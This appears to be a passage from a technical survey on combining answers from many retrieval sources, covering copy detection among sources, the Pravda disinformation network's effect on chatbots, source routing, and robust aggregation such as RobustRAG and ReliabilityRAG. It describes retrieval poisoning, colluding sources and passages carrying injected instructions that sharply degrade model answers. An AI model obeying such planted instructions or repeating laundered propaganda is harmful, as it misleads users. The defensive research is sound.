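The right fee is hard to set. As the previous section showed, five colluding sources out of nine can be enough to put a false answer ahead. At $1,000 per source, five identities would cost $5,000, which is little for a company that sells the drug in question, but the same fee might keep out a small patients' charity. Closed membership suits a federation of hospitals better, because the hospitals can confirm one another's identity.

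The open web has no such controls. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), describes plans to influence search engines and chatbots through Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks. The plan for Germany alone included about 200,000 pages. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their hosting company blocked them.

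### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Knowing who runs each source doesn't show where its content comes from. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, developed a test for copying that needs only the sources' answers. Their example has five sources that list where five researchers work:

| Researcher | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
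| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

Only S1 is right about everyone. S4 copies S3 exactly, and S5 copies S3 but introduces an error. A plain vote among S1, S2 and S3 gets four researchers right and ties on Carey. With all five sources, each of S3's answers gets at least three votes, so the vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

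Weighting the sources by how often they agree with the winners makes this worse. S3 and S4 agree with all five winners, while S1 agrees with only two, so the weights would favour S3 and its copy over the one source that is always right.

Dong and colleagues combine an accuracy-weighted vote with a test for copying. If a source has accuracy A and a question has n possible wrong answers, the source's vote counts as:

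vote score = log₂(n × A / (1 − A))

Each answer's score is the sum over the sources that gave it, and its probability is proportional to 2 raised to that sum. With n = 5 and accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, the scores of S1, S2 and S3 are 7.3, 2.9 and 1.7. (The paper prints two sets of scores that don't match each other. These values come from applying the formula with base-2 logarithms.) Among these three sources, the probability that Carey works at UCI is:

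161.7 / (161.7 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 3) = 0.92

The first three numbers in the denominator are for UCI, AT&T and BEA, and the final 3 is for the three wrong answers that no source gave.

The test for copying relies mainly on shared mistakes. Accurate sources often agree because there is only one true answer, but independent sources seldom make the same mistake because there are many ways to be wrong. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare this to how teachers catch students copying on a multiple-choice test.

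For sources X and Y, the test uses these probabilities for each question, where c is the share of a copier's answers that it copied:

| Result | X and Y are independent | Y copies from X |
|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | A_X × A_Y | c × A_X + (1 − c) × A_X × A_Y |
| Same false answer | F = (1 − A_X) × (1 − A_Y) / n | c × (1 − A_X) + (1 − c) × F |
| Different answers | D = 1 − A_X × A_Y − F | (1 − c) × D |

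The method multiplies the probabilities over all questions, does the same for copying in the other direction, and applies Bayes' rule. In the example, the prior probability is 0.5 for independence and 0.25 for copying in each direction.

S3 and S4 each have an accuracy of 0.4, and they share two true answers and three false ones. With c = 0.2 and n = 5:

- If they are independent, the probability of this pattern is 0.16² × 0.072³ = 0.0000096.
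- If one copied the other, it is 0.208² × 0.1776³ = 0.000242.

The pattern is about 25 times as likely under copying, so the probability that they are independent is only 4%. The table compares this pair with S1 and S2, and shows what happens if copiers take 80% of their answers instead of 20%:

| Pair | Same true answers | Same false answers | Different answers | Probability of independence, c = 0.2 | Probability of independence, c = 0.8 |
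|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 56% | 91% |
| S3 and S4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4% | 0.06% |

Dong and colleagues give 92% for S1 and S2. They state that c = 0.2, but their calculation uses 0.8, with some rounding. The value of c makes little difference for S3 and S4, because their three shared mistakes suggest copying with either value. It matters a lot for S1 and S2, because a source that copies 80% of its answers would seldom differ from the original on two questions out of five, while a source that copies only 20% easily could.

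The method then reduces the votes of likely copiers. It multiplies each source's vote by 1 − c × (probability of copying) for every source it has already counted. With c = 0.8 and the accuracies from the example, S3 keeps its full vote, S4 gets about 0.20 and S5 about 0.04, so their combined vote is 1.24 instead of 3. This corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy, where S1 and S2 agree and have a combined vote of about 1.9. For Carey, BEA would still win by 1.24 votes to 1, but UCI wins by 7.3 to 2.1 when the accuracy scores are included.

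The program starts without knowing the sources' accuracies, so it estimates them with the usual truth-discovery loop and repeats the copying test in each round. Dong and colleagues stress that it must consider copying starting in the first round. Otherwise, copied false answers may win the first vote, and the program will treat the copiers' shared mistakes as shared truths.

They tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, using the covers of 100 books as the correct answers. Plain voting got 71% right. Considering only accuracy raised this to 79%, considering only copying to 83%, and considering both to 87%. Varying c from 0.5 to 0.95 didn't change the results much, so c matters less with this much data than in the five-question example. The shops that others copied most weren't especially reliable, and a vote among the top ten got only 58% right.

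Of about 385,000 pairs of shops, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common, and 508 of these looked dependent. An aggregator can get more overlap by sending every source the same test questions, although each source will answer only those it covers.

A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying when the sources are usually right. In the clinicians' example, suppose the medicines register B (reliability 0.90) and the medical society C (0.80) give the same wrong dose. With n = 5 and c = 0.8, this raises the odds that C copied from B about twentyfold, while a shared correct dose raises them by a factor of only 1.2. But the aggregator needs a way to identify the dose as wrong, which is another reason to include test questions with independently checked answers.

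Some copying is hard to detect this way. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that a source may copy only one topic and write the rest itself, or it may lag so far behind the original that its answers no longer match the updated version. Comparing sources topic by topic would help detect partial copying, but would leave fewer questions for each test.

Sources can also share mistakes without copying. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of five programs that extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Three of them use similar extraction rules and made the same two mistakes. Each of the three found two-thirds of the true facts, so if they had been independent, all three would have found the same fact about 30% of the time. The actual figure was 50%. Two hospitals that convert old PDFs with the same software could similarly lose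 the same decimal point. An aggregator should discount their agreement too, even though neither copied the other.

### What copies do to a language model

An aggregator that puts retrieved passages in a prompt also has to consider how the language model responds to copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) first measured how common copies are. They split 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 into overlapping five-word sequences, then linked articles from different outlets if at least about 60% of one article's sequences also appeared in the other. They found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the collection and so left out many copies.

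Few of these articles involved plagiarism. Of 150 linked pairs, 52 were stories from news agencies, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages, and the researchers could later filter out most of these matches.

They then showed four language models 80 false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of false claims the models accepted. For the results in the fourth column, the models were also shown a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

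| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 3 copies with note | 3 reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models. The increase in Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate, from 0.64 to 0.76, wasn't statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report. The models could not have known which claims were true, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones.

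The note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims that came with it, including the true ones, although it accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report without a note. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one source. An aggregator that labels passages as copies could therefore cause a model to reject correct information. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly increase acceptance by any of the models, so an attacker would gain little by adding one. All four models are fairly old, and newer ones may respond differently.

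Removing the copies worked more consistently than describing them. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that learns from a stream of news, in which each lie had one original report and ten copies. When they showed the models only the earliest report from each chain of linked copies, acceptance of the lies fell by 0.10 to 0.24 for all four models. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

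This filter depends on finding the copies. Comparing word sequences found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but if each copy has an independent 8% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one out of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%. Each missed copy looks like a new source, so an attacker benefits from sending more of them. Rewording was even more effective at avoiding detection. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the comparison found none of the rewrites.

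The researchers therefore added a test based on names, dates, numbers and quotations. A reworded copy usually keeps these items, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to include new ones, such as another witness's name. The test flags the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of the items in it are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 also added invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

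Metales and colleagues then ran both tests on 15,084 real articles, into which they had inserted the true and false claims. These are the shares of false claims that phi4 accepted:

| Reports shown to phi4 | Copies | Reworded copies | Reworded copies with invented details | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| One per chain | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The improvement for ordinary copies is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same word-sequence comparison to find those copies. The other columns don't have this problem. Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4, but by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had also relied on repetition to accept true claims.

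The test is much worse at recognising when reports by human journalists draw on the same source. It flagged only 17% of 63 such pairs, because journalists who rewrite a press release usually add names and figures of their own. The opposite mistake may be more common with drug doses. Two independently written passages about the daily limit for paracetamol might both contain the drug's name, the figure of 4 grams and little else, so the test would treat one as a copy of the other.

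### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims. The sites produce no original content and republish material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network also publishes in dozens of languages, which makes its claims look more widespread to AI models, according to a passage from NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database. This combines copying with something close to a Sybil attack, and an aggregator that counted each site separately would greatly overestimate the evidence.

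Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots did so 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate the following month. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited Pravda in support of a false claim.

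Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim while flagging it as disinformation. They also dispute that Pravda has manipulated the chatbots. They think the main problem is *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to very specific questions that closely matched its stories. No answers to questions about widely debunked claims cited Pravda.

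A later audit supports the view that chatbots are vulnerable on these topics. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, counting answers that attributed the claim to someone or disputed it. When Mistral repeated a claim, it stated it as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. That is about 34% of all Mistral's answers about such claims and about 20% of Claude's.

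These percentages can't be compared directly with the 33% and 5% from 2025, because the researchers used different questions and definitions. GDI also built its questions from known data voids, so its results don't show how much better the models do on well-covered topics.

A propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event, so data voids and manipulation aren't really competing explanations. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye in Ukraine. GDI reports that this never happened, so mainstream media had nothing to cover. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the same topics.

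Blocking known sites may not help much. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers whose search results included any of them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number of answers agreeing with the claim was similar, at 10 out of 34 with the block and 13 without it. The sample was too small to rule out an effect, but the same claims may have reached Claude through copies on other sites.

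Removing copies has a similar limit in a data void. It might reduce 150 sites to one report, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of false claims after seeing only one report. The model also needs to recognise that one report may not be enough. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation.

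Chatbots often leave out this information. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their origin.

### Collusion

Colluding sources agree on the same false claim but write their own text, so methods that look for copied text can't detect them. In the experiment with real articles, phi4 accepted 62% of the colluders' lies when it saw all the reports and 61% when it saw one report from each chain.

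Dong and colleagues' test is more likely to detect sources that coordinate their lies because it compares answers rather than wording. Two sources that agree on many lies will share many false answers and look like copiers, but the test will probably miss a single shared lie.

For example, suppose B and C have answered 30 of the same questions, giving the same correct answer to 22 and different answers to 8. This is about what we would expect given their reliabilities if they were independent. B and C then agree to publish the same false dose for one drug. Even if the aggregator knows the dose is false, the test (with n = 5, c = 0.8 and the same priors as before) still gives a 99.8% probability that they are independent.

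A large group that colludes on most questions may escape by winning the votes, so that the program takes its shared lies for truths.

Metales and colleagues suggest looking at evidence outside the text, such as who owns each outlet and when it published. This could reveal a common owner or a copy that appeared a few hours after the original, but it could miss a secret agreement between separately owned sources. An aggregator that can't rule out collusion can instead use a method that tolerates up to a declared number of lying sources, whether or not they are working together.

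### Tracing claims to their original evidence

Some researchers try to identify where each claim originally came from instead of comparing every pair of sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, call this origin the *evidence root*. For example, ten news articles about the results of one clinical trial would have the same root. The researchers examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had already passed an automatic check for correctness. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages as support, but those pages didn't have independent roots.

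They developed a check with six steps:

1. The answer cites a relevant document for its main claim.
2. At least two of the cited sources support the claim.
3. Those sources have at least two independent roots.
4. The answer acknowledges any conflict between the sources.
5. It describes the agreement accurately, or attributes each side of the conflict to the right sources.
6. If there is a conflict, it takes into account the sources' authority, how recent they are and whether they are consistent.

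An answer's score is the number of the first step it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. A high score doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, because the check covers only how the answer uses its evidence.

Language models can apply this check fairly well. On 1,160 test cases, the small open model Qwen3-4B gave the correct score 38% of the time before training and 84% afterwards. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 80 times as many parameters, reached 87% without special training.

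Zhao and colleagues then used the trained checker to teach another model to write better answers from fixed sets of retrieved documents. Its average score on 512 questions, as judged by a separate model, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of this improvement came from better citations. The number of answers that failed one of the first two steps fell from 228 to 24, but among answers that reached the third step, the failure rate fell only from 43% to 35%. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because the model couldn't search again, and an honest answer can't cite two independent roots if all the supporting documents share one.

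The checker also has to infer the root from the retrieved documents. In the clinicians' example, if the retailer's portal E cites the medicines register B as the origin of a dose, the aggregator can count E and B as one source for that dose. If E copied the dose without citing B, the aggregator might discover the copying only when B contains an error and E repeats it.

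## Choosing which sources to ask

An aggregator with reliability estimates could send every question to every source and reconcile the answers afterwards. That may be the best plan with six sources, but the cost grows with the number of sources. When Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a separate answer from each of 1,000 sources, each question took 1,000 model calls, used about 627,000 tokens and cost 9.6 cents.

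Asking every source also tells every operator what users want to know. In the system from *Beyond Raw Context Transfer* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a server broadcasts each question to all members as a vector instead of text. Members can still work out roughly what the question is about by comparing the vector with their own documents. In the clinicians' example, source F's operator would learn which drugs doctors ask about and could write false passages to match.

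Each extra source also gives a bad passage another chance to reach the prompt. In *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* (Dhasade, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 73.4% of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects without retrieval, and 71.7% with passages from randomly chosen sources. The sources were all parts of Wikipedia, so the passages probably did harm because they were irrelevant rather than false.

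The problem of choosing which sources to ask is older than language models. In *Federated Search*, Shokouhi and Si define the field as searching several collections at once by sending each query to the ones most likely to have relevant answers, then merging the results into a single list. To choose those collections, the aggregator has to describe what each one holds.

### Describing what a source holds

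A cooperative operator can supply the description as a written summary, a table of how often each word occurs, or a *centroid*, the average of all the source's document vectors. A centroid suits a specialised source, but the average of a handbook's pages on heart drugs and skin creams may be close to neither topic. In *Federated Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), each member groups its material into clusters and uploads the centre of each cluster. The server scores a member by its best-matching centre.

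An operator who earns a fee per question, or wants to spread a false claim, has a reason to exaggerate what their source covers. Only the best-matching centre counts, so F could upload a centre for every popular drug without holding documents on most of them.

The aggregator can avoid relying on such descriptions by sampling documents through the source's ordinary search service. It searches for a common word, keeps the top few documents, picks a word from them as the next query, and repeats this until it has a few hundred documents. It can then compute a centroid or word counts from the sample.

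Two samples also give a rough estimate of the source's size. If each contains 200 documents and they have 20 in common, the second sample contains 10% of the first, which suggests a collection of 200 × 200 / 20 = 2,000 documents. The true figure is probably higher, because search engines return some documents far more often than others, which increases the overlap.

The aggregator uses a source's size to calculate how many documents each sampled one represents. Suppose it has sampled 200 of the 2,000 documents from A, the hospital pharmacy, and 300 of the 60,000 from D, the outdated handbook. Each sampled document then represents 10 documents in A or 200 in D. If the sampled documents closest to a question include six from A and one from D, the aggregator would estimate 60 relevant documents in A and 200 in D. It would then query D first, because the method estimates how much a source holds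 on a topic without checking whether the source is correct.

An operator who recognises the test queries could answer them with documents borrowed from elsewhere. Strings of single words are easy to recognise, so test queries that look like real questions are safer.

### RAGRoute

Dhasade and colleagues built RAGRoute, in which a small neural network selects the sources. For each source, the network uses the question's vector, the source's centroid and a code that identifies the source to estimate the probability that the source is relevant. This takes less than a millisecond.

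To create training examples, the system sends questions to every source and collects 50 passages from each. A reranker orders all the passages, and a source counts as relevant if at least one of its passages is in the top 15.

The researchers used three benchmarks. MIRAGE has medical questions and four collections, and MMLU has the academic questions, which they paired with Wikipedia split into ten parts. FeB4RAG was designed for federated search and has 790 questions and 13 collections with eight different embedding models. The last four columns show the percentage of correct answers:

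| Benchmark | Sources | Average number asked | No retrieval | Random sources | RAGRoute | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 4 | 2.98 | 60.6 | 65.0 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| MMLU | 10 | 1.93 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| FeB4RAG | 13 | 9.20 | – | – | – | – |

On MMLU, RAGRoute skipped eight of the ten sources and scored one percentage point lower than with all ten. The average response time fell from about 10 seconds to 4.75, mainly because the reranker had fewer passages to compare. On MIRAGE, it queried three of the four sources and did only slightly better than choosing three at random.

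FeB4RAG has no reference answers, so it can show whether a router picks relevant sources but not whether the final answers improve. Its definition of relevance is also generous. A language model grades each passage, and a single "minimally relevant" passage is enough for the source to count. RAGRoute's results imply that about nine of the 13 sources are relevant to an average question. A program that always asked all 13 would have an F1 of about 0.82, compared with 0.885 for RAGRoute. (F1 combines the share of chosen sources that are relevant with the share of relevant sources that were chosen.)

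Dhasade and colleagues assume that every source is known and trusted. Without that assumption, the training method causes a problem. The reranker does not assess whether a passage is true, so the network would learn that F is a good source to ask about doses.

### Routers from 2026

A language model can also choose sources by reading their descriptions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this method handles new kinds of questions better than a small classifier does, but it adds a model call to every question. The method is also not very accurate yet. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) tested four models on 1,680 questions, and their average F1 for choosing sources ranged from 0.34 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.60 for Gemma 4 31B.

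*Wayfinder* (Romero and Karypis, 2026) describes a router that learns from citations. Whenever an AI agent cites a document that a source returned, the router stores the document and the question under that source's name, keeping up to 100 records per source. For a new question, it looks up the 25 most similar records, and an 8-billion-parameter language model uses them to recommend sources. Romero and Karypis trained this model on other sets of sources and shuffled the names so that it would learn to use the records instead of memorising which name goes with which topic.

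They compared it with a router that matches questions to descriptions, and with a *bandit* algorithm, which learns by trial and error and gives a bonus to sources it has rarely tried. The last three columns show F1 as a percentage:

| Sources | Number | Descriptions | Bandit | Wayfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one medical collection | 50 | 22.7 | 26.5 | 47.7 |
| Parts of Wikipedia | 50 | 30.4 | 9.6 | 64.7 |
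| Email, chat, issue tracker, wiki and code | 5 | 98.9 | 71.8 | 86.6 |

Descriptions work very well when the sources are clearly different, and poorly when they overlap. On the Wikipedia sources, always choosing the five largest would have scored 33.6, more than every router except Wayfinder. The medical result is based on only 42 questions. Before the test, the researchers filled Wayfinder's memory with citations from earlier questions, so these figures don't show how well it works when it is new to a set of sources.

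Wrong citations harm Wayfinder more than missing ones. In the test with five sources, deleting half of the citations did no harm, but attributing 10% of them to the wrong source cut F1 from 82 to 64. False documents are also a risk, because a citation shows that the agent used a document even if the document is wrong. If an agent cites F's false doses, Wayfinder will recommend F more often.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RealRoute*, argue against choosing sources in advance. Their system queries every source, then limits how many passages each can contribute, with a higher limit for the source that seems most suitable. With GPT-4o and two overlapping sources, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.3%, when querying only one source, to 53.7%. With four sources that were more varied, both methods got 56.7%, but RealRoute used 37% more tokens. An aggregator with a handful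 of similar, trusted sources can therefore reasonably query them all.

### Reliable sources that have an answer

None of these routers uses reliability to choose sources. A router that asked only the most reliable sources might find nothing on the question. RA-RAG, the method of Hwang and colleagues, goes through sources in order of estimated reliability, skips any for which the answer is "I don't know", and keeps the first four that return a relevant answer.

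The researchers compared this rule with asking the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance, and with asking all of them. These are the shares of correct answers with GPT-4o-mini:

| Sources | Four most reliable | Four most reliable with a relevant answer | All | Model calls under RA-RAG's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.588 | 0.597 | 0.597 | 4.87 |
| 10 | 0.663 | 0.727 | 0.744 | 6.79 |
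| 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.768 | 0.780 | 8.66 |

With 1,000 sources, the rule uses 99.1% fewer tokens than asking them all and is only 1.2 percentage points less accurate. It needs 8.66 calls on average to find four relevant answers, so about 46% of the sources it asks give a relevant answer. Without the relevance check, the top four sources would give fewer than two relevant answers on average, which explains most of the drop in accuracy to 0.689.

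The limit of four suits a large pool, where the top of the list contains many good sources. It would work badly for the clinicians' assistant. If the gaps in coverage are independent, the first five sources supply four relevant answers on 39% of questions, so the aggregator would ask F on the other 61%. With a limit of two, it would ask F on only 4%.

Even then, F could be the only source with information on a rare drug, so its answer would win the vote. Requiring a minimum reliability would prevent this. If no source that meets the minimum has an answer, the aggregator can report that it found no reliable answer.

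### Giving new sources a trial

A new source has no record, so it has no place in RA-RAG's order until the next round of testing.

Lu and colleagues choose sources at random, in proportion to their usefulness scores, which rise when the model relies on their documents. Suppose five established sources have scores of 50 each and a new one starts at 10. Its chance of being the first source drawn is 10/260 = 3.8%. If the others reach 500 while it stays at 10, the chance falls to 10/2,510 = 0.4%. A source's score changes only when its documents make it into the prompt, so a rarely asked source has few chances to raise it, and a good source that is unlucky early on may never recover.

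A simple solution is to reserve 5% of questions for testing sources. On these questions, the aggregator asks its usual sources plus one that has given few recent answers. It scores the extra source's answer but keeps its passages out of the prompt, so a bad source can't affect what the user reads. After 100 scored answers, the aggregator admits the source if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its reliability is above a minimum, such as 0.7.

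With 1,000 questions a day, there would be 50 trials a day. A new source with a coverage of 0.5 would answer 25 of them and reach 100 answers in four days. If it got 90 of the 100 right, the interval would be about 0.84 to 0.96, and the aggregator would admit it. A source that got 70 right, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.79, would have to wait until it had more answers.

An attacker could block the trials by registering many sources. If 100 fake sources joined along with one real one, each would get a trial about every two days, and the real source would need more than a year to finish. The aggregator could limit this by allowing each verified owner only one source on trial at a time. Untested operators also see the trial questions, so the aggregator should choose questions without private details.

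### Merging the results

Once the chosen sources reply, the aggregator has to combine their passages into a single ranking. The sources' scores may not be comparable, especially if they come from different embedding models. *Federated Vector Retrieval across Heterogeneous VectorDBs* (Lim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) compares several solutions.

*Reciprocal rank fusion*, the position-based rule that Stripelis and colleagues use, adds up a passage's scores if several lists contain it. *CombMNZ* first rescales each source's scores so that its best passage gets 1 and its worst gets 0, which means that even a source with nothing relevant would have a passage with a score of 1. It then adds up each passage's scores and multiplies the total by the number of lists that contain the passage.

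Both methods also give higher scores to passages that are copied across sources. Under reciprocal rank fusion, a passage that ranks tenth in two lists scores 2/70 = 0.029, while one that ranks first in a single list scores 1/61 = 0.016. The aggregator should therefore remove copies before it ranks the passages.

Lim and colleagues developed HVMap, which learns to translate vectors from one embedding model into another. It compares each passage with the question in both models' vector spaces, then weights the original score 0.7 and the translated score 0.3. HVMap ranked results better than the two simple methods in most tests, but on one of six general datasets, both did better than HVMap for two of the three pairs of embedding models. It also needs access to the sources' vectors and embedding models, which an independent operator may refuse to share.

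The aggregator can instead ignore the sources' scores and run its own reranker on the text of the passages, as RAGRoute does. This prevents operators from inflating their scores, although they can still write passages to match likely questions. Reranking is also slow. When Dhasade and colleagues asked all ten sources on MMLU, it took 6.3 of the total 10 seconds.

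## Combining answers when some sources may be wrong or lying

The simplest way to combine sources is to put all their passages into one prompt and let the model write an answer. A single bad passage can then determine the answer. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write biographies from ten passages found through Google Search, and another model gave them an average grade of 81 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked passage with one that contained instructions for GPT-4o-mini, the average fell to 9.8.

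A replacement passage with false claims but no instructions lowered the grade only to 72.9. False claims alone reduce smaller models' accuracy more. On 100 questions about the news, one false passage in the last position cut Mistral 7B's accuracy from 64% to 17%.

The reliability-weighted vote limits this damage, but it depends on track records, and an intruder who takes over a source can inherit its record. Other methods don't use track records and instead limit the damage that a few passages or sources can do.

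### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method that splits the retrieved passages into groups that don't overlap, has the model answer the question from each group separately, and then combines the answers. A bad passage can affect only its own group's answer. If each of ten passages forms its own group, two bad passages can change at most two of the ten answers.

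Combining free text is harder than counting votes because the same answer can appear in different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha". RobustRAG offers two methods. One counts the keywords in the separate answers, drops the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. The other builds a single answer word by word. At each step, the model reads each group separately and gives a probability to each possible next word, and the method averages these probabilities across the groups.

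The method can also produce a *robustness certificate*, a proof that the final answer to a particular question will stay correct even if an attacker rewrites up to a stated number of passages. Suppose the aggregator takes a plain vote among ten separate answers. Eight give the daily limit for paracetamol as 4 grams, and two are "I don't know". An attacker who replaces any two passages can at most reduce the correct answer to six votes and add two votes for 40 grams, so 4 grams still wins whatever the two passages contain.

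If only three of the ten passages had the answer, the attacker could replace two of those and win two votes to one. Shares this low are common. In three sets of questions, Shen and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in only 19% to 31% of the retrieved passages. The abstract of *Certifiably Robust RAG Against Retrieval Corruption* therefore limits its certificates to "certain queries".

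A vote among separate answers also lets many attacks succeed. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested such a vote against its own poisoning attack, which produced the attacker's answer 57.5% of the time without the vote. The vote reduced this to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten. Adding a reranker and a second search method reduced it to 21.3%, but responses took 11 times as long. The vote treated two answers as the same if their vectors were similar enough, which might not distinguish "4 grams" from "40 grams".

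### The largest set of passages that agree

Shen and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on RobustRAG, use the separate answers to choose passages instead of counting votes. Their method, ReliabilityRAG, has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. The program drops passages that lead to "I don't know".
2. A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
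3. The program draws a graph in which each passage is a point, and a line joins any two passages whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of passages with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
5. The model writes the final answer from the full text of the passages in that set.

The paper's example has five passages, two of them corrupted, and two sets tie for largest. These invented answers about paracetamol lead to the same tie:

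| Rank | Passage | Answer from this passage alone | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 4 grams | 4 |
| 2 | Honest | 4 grams for adults | 4 |
| 3 | Honest | No more than 4 grams in 24 hours | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | Corrupted | 40 grams | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Corrupted | 4 grams or 40 grams | 3 |

The contradiction test should also have linked passage 5 to passages 1 and 2, but it missed those contradictions because "4 grams or 40 grams" partly agrees with both passages. The test finds a contradiction in every set of four passages, but none in two sets of three, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The program keeps {1, 2, 3} because passage 3 ranks higher than passage 5, and this excludes both corrupted passages. If passages 3 and 5 had swapped ranks, the same rule would have kept a corrupted passage and dropped an uncorrupted one.

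The vague answer in passage 5 copies an attack that Shen and colleagues designed against their own method. In a version that uses 50 passages, the top-ranked bad passage entered the final set on 72% of questions under this attack, up from 61%. But accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually gave the answer that the other passages supported.

This table shows the percentage of correct answers to 500 questions from Natural Questions, when one of ten passages contained instructions for the model:

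| Model | Method | No attack | Attack in first passage | Attack in last passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | One prompt | 58.4 | 37.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RobustRAG (keywords) | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.2 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One prompt | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

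RobustRAG is about as stable as ReliabilityRAG, but it scores six or seven percentage points lower when there is no attack. The gap is wider for longer answers, because a list of keywords leaves out most of the passages' content. GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored about 61 with RobustRAG even without an attack, and at least 78 with ReliabilityRAG in every condition.

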